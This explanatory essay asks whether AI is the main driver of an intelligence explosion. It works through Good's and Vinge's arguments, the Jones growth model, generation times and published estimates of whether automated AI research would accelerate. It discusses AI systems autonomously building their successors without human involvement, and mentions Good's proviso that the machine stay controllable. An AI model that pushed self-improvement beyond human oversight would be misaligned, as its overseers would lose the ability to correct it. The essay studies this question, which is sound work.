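# Is AI the main driver of an intelligence explosion?

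## Where the question comes from and what it asks

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. A mind or machine becomes good enough at raising intelligence to improve itself or build a successor, and the improved version or successor takes the next step faster. Nobody has observed one. Most people who discuss the idea today have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but the definition doesn't require a computer program. Selecting embryos for intelligence, connecting brains to machines, organising people into better networks and copying a brain into software could each, in principle, produce a more intelligent agent that then produces an even more intelligent one. Whether AI is the main driver depends on how these routes compare and on what "main driver" means, which isn't obvious.

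### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Since people had managed to design that machine, it could presumably design something better still. Its successor would be a better designer again, and so on. The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists two precursors, Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and a 1959 version of Good's own argument.

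Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later retellings often drop that condition, though the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) kept it when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

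The premises of Good's argument support only the claim that a machine better than its designers could design a better machine. Getting from there to a runaway requires the further assumption that the gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. If each machine improved on its predecessor by only half as much as that predecessor had improved on the one before, the improvements would never stop, but their total would be finite and the machines would approach a ceiling. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input, such as data or computing power, cannot keep pace with the rest.

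In another respect, Good's condition was stricter than necessary. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can start a cycle of self-improvement even if it is worse than them at diplomacy or plumbing. Cunningham and colleagues' models therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could improve much faster than broad ones, in which case the explosion would occur inside the laboratories but have much weaker effects outside them.

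Nothing in the logic is specific to machines, either. In *SRG 4*, one week's discussion in an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a commenter rewrote Good's passage with "person" in place of "machine" and "improvement of people" in place of "design of machines", and asked whether it still worked. Another participant replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence. This objection seems to count equally against both versions, since the best designer around may still not be good enough to design a better one. A different reply does favour machines, namely that a person of unheard-of ability would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field at once.

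### Routes to greater intelligence

Vinge used the word "Singularity" for the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he described four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. The first three depend largely on computer hardware. Because that hardware was improving steadily, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

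He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in people the hardest development problems have already been solved. Of the amplification projects he listed, he thought the worldwide Internet was advancing fastest and might get there before anything else.

Bostrom's list, two decades later, has five paths. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and its sequel summarise the chapter:

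- Artificial intelligence: people develop software that reaches human-level ability and passes it, without copying any particular brain.
- Whole brain emulation: technicians scan a brain in great detail, turn the scan into a computer model of the relevant structures, and run the model.
- Biological cognition: better nutrition brings modest gains, and genetic selection might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.
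- Brain-computer interfaces: implants give their users abilities such as perfect recall or fast arithmetic, though Bostrom doubted that this path would lead as far as superintelligence.
- Networks and organisations: better communication, incentives and institutions make a connected group of people more capable as a whole.

Only emulation is missing from Vinge's list. An emulated brain on fast hardware would start out as "weakly superhuman", his term for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog might think for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. But speed may be enough for a feedback loop, because a researcher who thinks ten times as fast shortens every step that consists of thinking.

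Bostrom drew some confidence from the number of paths to superintelligence, since having several makes it more likely that one will succeed. A commenter in *SRG 4* objected that the paths are few and not independent, and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now. Someone answered that a team of people with steadily improving AI tools has no upper limit either. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The disagreement is partly about how to divide credit between people and their tools, and the same problem arises in deciding which technology "drives" an intelligence explosion.

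All these routes lead to greater intelligence. Vinge deliberately excluded technical change that does not, such as cheap fusion power and faster aircraft. John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, according to his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, but Vinge believed that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds we would get a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. He reasoned that ordinary inventions don't make their inventors more intelligent, so human ability continues to limit what can be designed. Hardware improvement would level off because nobody could automate the complex design work, and the result would be a golden age that was also an end of progress. A greater intelligence would be a more capable inventor, and so could produce its own successors on a shorter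 time scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used "Singularity" in the same sense, argued in 1999 and 2000 that people who want it should work on AI first. In this sense, fusion power matters to an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up one of the routes, for instance by running more computers.

### How developers make an AI model

Good imagined a machine that designs machines, and he thought its builders would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The AI systems of the 2020s are made differently. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with random numbers and feed the network huge amounts of text. At each point in the text, the network predicts what comes next, and a training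 program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. In later rounds, the training program makes the network more likely to produce outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, such as code that passes its tests.

All this takes computing power, or "compute". Once training ends, the developers can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows. They call running a model "inference", and each answer also takes a little compute.

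Outsiders tend to overlook how much compute goes into testing ideas. A researcher thinks of a change to the network's structure, the training data or the training method, trains a trial model to see whether the change helps, and usually finds that it does not. The few changes that help go into the next big training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

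Successful ideas add to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure in the same paper, the training time needed to match GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Developers can also make a model more capable with more training compute or better data, and in practice they have pursued all three together.

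In an AI laboratory, Good's loop begins when a model helps researchers find a better training method, or finds one without them. The developers use that method to train a more capable model, which is more help in the next search. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. It doesn't require a model to change its own weights directly.

### Feedback, automation and acceleration

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for a process in which each improvement to a system increases its ability to make the next one, but people use the term for very different things. Two of the economists behind the paper sorted some of these usages in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses what AI systems can do. Some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential,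 and still others for a process that runs without people. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be trivially true, false, or extraordinary, depending on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues drop the term for technical purposes and define several narrower ones.

Feedback is the weakest of these. A system has feedback when its outputs later become its inputs. For example, engineers design new computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips. The economists think that most technologies have feedback and that AI has had it for a long time. Feedback is not enough to make a technology take off. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors use their own products, but they have needed an ever larger research effort to keep improving steadily.

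Full automation is a much stronger condition, in which AI improves itself without human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark described this as each version of the company's AI, Claude, building the next without human involvement. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from "automatability", the point at which AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because new methods spread slowly or regulators require it.

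Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of training compute, stop growing. This definition applies regardless of who or what does the work. A technology's threshold is the point at which its feedback loop becomes strong enough to sustain this acceleration.

Full automation of AI research and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. Progress could slow even if an AI system did every part of the research, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. A fixed staff of human researchers could see their work accelerate year after year if their AI tools improved quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty. Even after crossing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the loop may weaken when it runs into a bottleneck, ending the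 acceleration after a short time.

The economists use "intelligence explosion" only for the more extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations behave this way, but no physical system could do so for long. The older, looser sense, which comes from Good, requires only a rapid rise in capabilities that feeds on itself.

### What "main driver" can mean

Someone who asks whether AI is the main driver of an intelligence explosion may be asking which technology will reach the threshold first (order), or which field would bring the date forward most if it received a given amount of extra money or talent (leverage). Or they may be asking which technology contributes most to the growth of intelligence once the process is running (shares). A forecaster mostly needs to know the order. Anyone deciding what to fund or slow down needs to know the leverage. The size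 of a field is a poor guide to leverage, because one more researcher may add little where thousands already work.

These questions can have different answers because progress on one route can speed up another. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a pair of diagrams of the book's argument, has arrows running from human enhancement and from organisations into both AI and brain emulation. Bostrom explained why in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He wrote that enhancing human intelligence would hasten the day when machines overtake people, rather than enable people to keep up, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

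The answers can diverge widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on present trends AI would cross the threshold in forty years, and no other technology would do so in less than sixty. An extra billion dollars for AI laboratories brings the date forward by only one year, because the laboratories lack good ideas more than money. The same billion spent on embryo selection produces a group of exceptional computer scientists after twenty-five years, and they bring the date forward by five years. The resulting AI works out how to emulate human brains, and large numbers of emulated researchers do most of the research from then on. In this example, AI crosses the threshold first, embryo selection has the most leverage per dollar, and emulation accounts for the largest share of the research.

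The leverage answer is also the easiest to overturn. If AI crosses the threshold in ten years instead of forty, the selected children will still be in primary school, and the billion would have done more good, or more harm, if spent in the laboratories.

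## When a self-improving technology speeds up

Good's argument works only if the gains don't shrink too fast from one generation to the next. A better technology can supply more or better researchers, which speeds up the next improvement, but the easy improvements run out, which slows it down. A standard model of economic growth quantifies both effects and gives a condition for acceleration that applies to every route.

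### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in ordinary economies, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it in their work on AI. It has one equation, in which the sign ^ means "to the power of":

new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (stock of ideas)^(1−β)

For AI software, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency. For computer chips, it could be the number of transistors that fit on a given area.

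The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would have twice as many ideas per year. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate work and spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers have only about 1.5 times as many ideas. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.4, each doubling of the stock cuts that percentage by about a quarter.

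With any positive β, a fixed research staff makes slower and slower percentage progress, so steady progress requires a growing staff. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) recounts Jones's explanation that the staff grew because better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and a larger population included more researchers.

Now suppose that the technology does the research itself. Once AI models can do a researcher's job, an improvement that halves the computing power each copy needs lets the same computers run twice as many copies. Research effort then rises in step with the stock of ideas. Replacing "research effort" with "stock of ideas" in the equation, and dividing both sides by the stock, gives

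percentage growth per year = constant × (stock of ideas)^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Growth therefore accelerates only when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1.5, keeping up the pace through one doubling of the technology takes two-thirds of a doubling of effort. A fully automated loop supplies a whole doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. If each doubling of the technology supplied only half a doubling of effort, because people still did much of the work, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

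Other authors use different measures for the same threshold. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues add up elasticities, the percentage change in new ideas when the stock of ideas rises by one per cent. In this example, the direct effect and the effect through automated researchers are each 0.6, which also gives 1.2. All three measures pass 1 at the same point, but an r of 1.5 in one paper and an r of 1.2 in another may describe the same technology.

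In this version of the model, the number of researchers keeps growing, but none is smarter than the first. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a technology has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r = 1.5, and its first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before, so the first four take 6, 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. The times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. At that point the equation gives an infinite value.

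With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r falls to 0.8. Each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and there is no limit date. The table compares both cases to that of a steady technology, for which λ and β are equal.

| Improvement since the start | Months at r = 1.5 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 | 30 | 35 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 35 | 60 | 84 |
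| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 43 | 120 | 251 |

The difference between the cases is modest over the first five doublings, when noisy measurements could easily lead someone to mistake one for another, but it later becomes enormous. Even the technology whose progress fades improves a thousandfold in seven years, so a loop below the threshold can change a great deal before it slows down.

The value of r doesn't determine any dates. If the first doubling took five years instead of six months, every figure in the table would be ten times larger, and the accelerating technology would reach its limit after almost 39 years.

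People can use the model without believing in the infinity, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in it. The equation may describe a real process well while the technology improves by many orders of magnitude, then fail some time before the limit date.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

The first nuclear reactor shows how much the speed of growth can depend on the length of a cycle. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942 let each neutron in their pile of uranium and graphite produce, on average, 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that uranium fission releases only after a delay. If the neutrons released at once had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every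 tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

The Jones equation assumes that every small gain immediately helps the search for the next one, but a real gain must first go through testing, training or manufacture. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long it takes to go round the loop from one gain to the next. For loops that could improve AI, he estimates this time at seconds for the software tools around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

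His main result is that growth can reach an infinite value at a finite date (a vertical asymptote) only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, however short, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains become.

The trips must shrink fast enough that their total time is finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Trips of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on meet it, because infinitely many of them add up to two years. Trips of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The only other requirement for an infinite value is that the gains add up without bound, and one extra unit per trip is enough for that. Reaching an infinite value therefore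 depends almost entirely on trips getting shorter rather than gains getting bigger.

If the gains in the accelerating case above arrive with a delay, in one batch every six months, the growth rate still keeps rising forever, but the technology has a finite value at every date. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 as before, the first batch still doubles the technology, and the eighth multiplies it by five. After 48 months the technology is about 5,000 times better than at the start, whereas in the continuous equation it reached infinity at 46 months.

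Growth of this kind eventually exceeds any exponential but has no asymptote. It cannot occur in the Jones equation with automated researchers, because any r above 1 leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that a slightly different equation permits it even without delays. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the technology grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially. Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces such growth, but it is the normal result of a strong feedback loop when improvements come in steps. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would therefore not prove that an asymptote lay ahead.

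Ord thinks generation times probably have a floor. He finds it plausible that growth rates would climb while automation shortens the cycle from human to machine speed, then hold steady at a high percentage, and finally fall as the technology approaches some ceiling. This doesn't reassure him, because even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would produce a decade of progress each year.

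*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in its model. It divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research problems get harder. In the Jones model with automated researchers, this ratio is λ/β. The effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The delay limits the speed of this growth. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers and computers the developers add.

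In Burtsev's simplest model, adding researchers and computers speeds up progress but doesn't change the ratio, because it equally speeds up the gains and the rate at which problems get harder. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop has crossed the threshold, and a loop that has only just crossed it may look ordinary.

The Jones equation also keeps β constant. In Burtsev's model, problems instead get harder without limit as a technology nears the best that its basic approach allows. The ratio must then eventually fall below 1, and the acceleration ends unless somebody finds a new approach. In his illustration, AI without feedback reaches broad competence after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback that never crosses the threshold shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, and his strongest feedback cuts them to 4.5 and just under 5. He chose the 24 years to fit surveys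 of experts and picked the feedback strengths to produce different patterns, so none of these times is a forecast. Because feedback compounds, it brings the later milestone forward by far more years than the earlier one.

### Whether researchers multiply faster than problems harden

The algebra doesn't show whether any real technology has an r above 1. Yudkowsky framed the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", the extra ability that a mind gains by using its present ability to develop faster hardware, a larger brain or better algorithms. If each step requires exponentially more work than the last, the process dies out. If returns roughly match the investment, growth resembles that of the world economy, which has been approximately exponential for decades. An explosion occurs only if returns are high and each cycle of reinvestment is short.

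Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also pointed out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all left neurons as slow as before, so the growth record of human societies may understate what a mind that can rewrite itself would achieve. He admitted that his summary of evolution was greatly oversimplified. Neither argument yields a number for the returns, and he presented their size as an open problem.

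David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks, by contrast, that the record shows research getting harder as a field advances. He compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

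*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest evidence. It splits growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each one, and measures both across industries, products and firms. Research effort was rising substantially nearly everywhere, and productivity was falling sharply. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an earlier version of the paper put the fall in chip research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues conclude that steady exponential growth came from ever more research effort. The Jones model implies the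 same when β is positive.

The usual reply is that AI changes the supply of researchers. Drugs can't do research, so the pharmaceutical industry had to hire every additional scientist. If a technology can do the research that improves it, each improvement adds to the research workforce.

Thorstad answers that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who works on it. He grants that artificial researchers would cope better with one cause of falling productivity, which is how much a scientist now has to learn. But he expects even a small decline in productivity to slow progress severely as it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

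He is right that β doesn't disappear when machines take over the research, but the workforce compounds as well. In his own example of Moore's law, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, which means each doubling of density needed only about 15 per cent more researchers to keep up the pace. If the researchers had been software running on those chips, and their numbers had doubled with every doubling of density, research effort would have grown far faster than the problems got harder.

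So the evidence from Bloom and colleagues is compatible with a strong loop. It rules out self-sustaining acceleration only in industries where the researchers are people and don't grow in number as the product improves. This is why Cunningham and colleagues can put semiconductors well below the threshold even though r for chips is high.

An r of 5 doesn't show that automated chip research would explode, though, because the estimate comes from a workforce that grew by about 7 per cent a year, not one that doubled within months. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts, as a judgement rather than a measured result, that developers will see more loss and repetition as they put more agents and computing power into a problem. In the Jones model, this means that λ falls as effort rises. In the accelerating case above, a drop in λ from 0.6 to below 0.4 would end the acceleration.

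Progress also depends on inputs other than researchers, such as new chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and take time to build. More intelligence in the laboratory doesn't automatically provide them. Thorstad borrows an example from computer science. If nine-tenths of a procedure can run faster but the remaining tenth cannot, the whole procedure will never run more than ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to a research programme that spends a tenth of its time waiting for a physical process. Such a limit still allows a large speed-up, but it ends the acceleration.

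Thorstad and Ord also disagree about what counts as growth in intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Ord objects that Elo scores, the usual chess ratings, measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. His objection weakens the chess and Go evidence but doesn't affect the weather prediction results. Neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure how much an improvement speeds up the research that produces the next one, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

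An explosion requires the loop to stay strong while the technology improves by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's most durable objection is that evidence from one stretch of the technology's history cannot establish that it will. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord, who takes explosive growth more seriously, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He finds that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still counts strong returns as some evidence for one.

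### Three tests for any route

Loop strength is the product of two numbers. The first is how many times research effort doubles when the technology doubles once, and the second, r, is how many times the technology doubles when research effort doubles once. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Moore's law has had a high r, but faster chips have added little research effort because they helped chip designers without replacing them. Economists have begun to estimate r for AI software. For a route such as genetic enhancement, the same calculation would have to start with how many more discoveries a more intelligent generation of scientists makes, and how many of those improve genetic enhancement itself.

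Generation time must include the slowest step that the loop cannot skip. If a route works by producing more capable children, that step is growing up, and only about four generations fit in a century. A loop that doubled ability every 25 years would multiply it by 16 in a century, while one that increased ability by 20 per cent every six months would exceed that gain within eight years.

Distance to the threshold is the hardest of the three to measure. If a loop is already running, the distance is how much stronger the loop must still become. Burtsev stresses that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability, such as matching a human expert. If nobody has built the technology yet, the distance also includes the years of ordinary human research needed before the loop can start. Emulated brains, once built, might have a strong loop and a short cycle, but still come decades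 after a weaker loop that is already running.

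## How strong the loop is when AI improves AI software

In estimating how strong this loop is, most researchers assume a fixed supply of chips, because a lab can use an improved model almost as soon as training ends. They ask whether software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

### One trip round the loop

A better method can reduce the compute needed to run a model, so the laboratory can run more copies, or the compute needed to train one, so it can train a more capable model with the same amount. Either way, the laboratory has more research capacity to search for the next improvement.

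*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that if models could do everything a researcher does, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. Those computers can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. The estimate divides that by the half a million or so tokens that models produced on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or about one working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's. Even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

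Such a workforce would speed up research at once. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and even when AI does all the research, that happens only if r is above 1.

### Estimates of r for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r for software is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, as above for Moore's law. This method works best over a period of steady progress.

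In an early estimate from 2024, Ege Erdil and two colleagues found an r of 0.83 for computer chess, which would leave even a fully automated loop below the threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Its estimated range for r, 1 to 4, was more favourable to an explosion. Another Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used 1.2 as its central value.

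In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated the Jones model separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table gives most of these figures, as compiled by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

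| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Of their three intervals, only the one for language models is entirely above 1.

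The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, because they assume that the measurements of progress and effort are accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is plentiful than when it is scarce. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

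Other errors push the estimates down. Most studies leave out improvements to the later rounds of training and to the tools that models use. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers, although a brilliant researcher may have ideas that no number of mediocre ones would have. Counting authors could distort r in either direction, because advances often come from neighbouring fields whose workforces grew at different rates.

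I would not put much weight on the second decimal place of these estimates, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realise. Still, most central estimates are above 1, including the one for the kind of model that laboratories now use for research. This evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that diminishing returns must stop a fully automated loop.

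### Ten times faster within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would imply after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. After 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, software is about 360 times as efficient as at the start and is improving ten times as fast.

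The 17 months start when AI can do all the research, not now. The calculation also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption the authors call potentially questionable. It doesn't account for shortages of computing power and data. It is conservative in one respect, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones.

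Its λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since λ is usually below 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would have 2.6 times as many ideas. The date depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. That would still be fast, but the estimate is sensitive to λ, which nobody has measured well.

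Training time is another difficulty. Large training runs can take three months or more, but the calculation allows less than three months for the third doubling and only about two weeks for the ninth. A laboratory could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run. More efficient methods would also shorten the run needed to reach a given capability. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either workaround can help. If laboratories cannot shorten the cycle, Ord's argument about generation times applies, and progress would come in batches that could be large but would be more than two weeks apart.

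Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. For a simulation, Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation before it approached those limits. If they are even roughly right, a 360-fold gain would fall far short of the limits, but nobody has measured where the limits are.

### How close the loop is today

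People still do much of AI research, so doubling efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how much it raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

They start with the return to research, which is the same quantity as r. Efficiency triples each year in the estimate of algorithmic progress they use, and research staff and the computing power available for experiments also grew roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1. They then estimate how much capability rises with efficiency. Using Epoch's data on training compute, they find that each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points, or 4.5 points per doubling.

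The remaining question is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must add about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, that upgrade would have had to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

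The paper compares this figure with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

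In the Jones model's terms, each doubling of efficiency has increased research effort by 0.56 of a doubling. With r at 1, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

According to the paper, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It comes from a survey of staff's own impressions, published in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if engineering were four times faster, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. Correcting for these problems would lower the 9 per cent.

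The required gain of 15 per cent could be wrong too. One estimate for the whole development process has efficiency growing tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to 7 per cent, so the loop would already be above the threshold on the 9 per cent figure. The required gain could also be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If laboratories are now increasing research effort much faster than before without a matching rise in efficiency growth, the return is below 1. The authors left this compute out because they don't know how much the laboratories spend on it and their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024.

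The value of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it assumes that better algorithms raise capability the same way more training compute does. That assumption fails if some algorithms work well only at a scale the laboratory cannot afford.

A second method in the same paper provides a cross-check. Older estimates suggest that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more computing power for running AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the gain in total research effort. For that gain to reach 15 per cent per point, the share would have to be about half if the 30 per cent estimate is right, and all of it if the 15 per cent estimate is right. Laboratories do not publish the share, but if it is still small, as the authors suspect, this method also puts the present loop well below the threshold.

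They nevertheless expect the gain per point to be rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do much research. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the value could have been much lower at the start and be higher now. In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

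### More researchers or more capable ones

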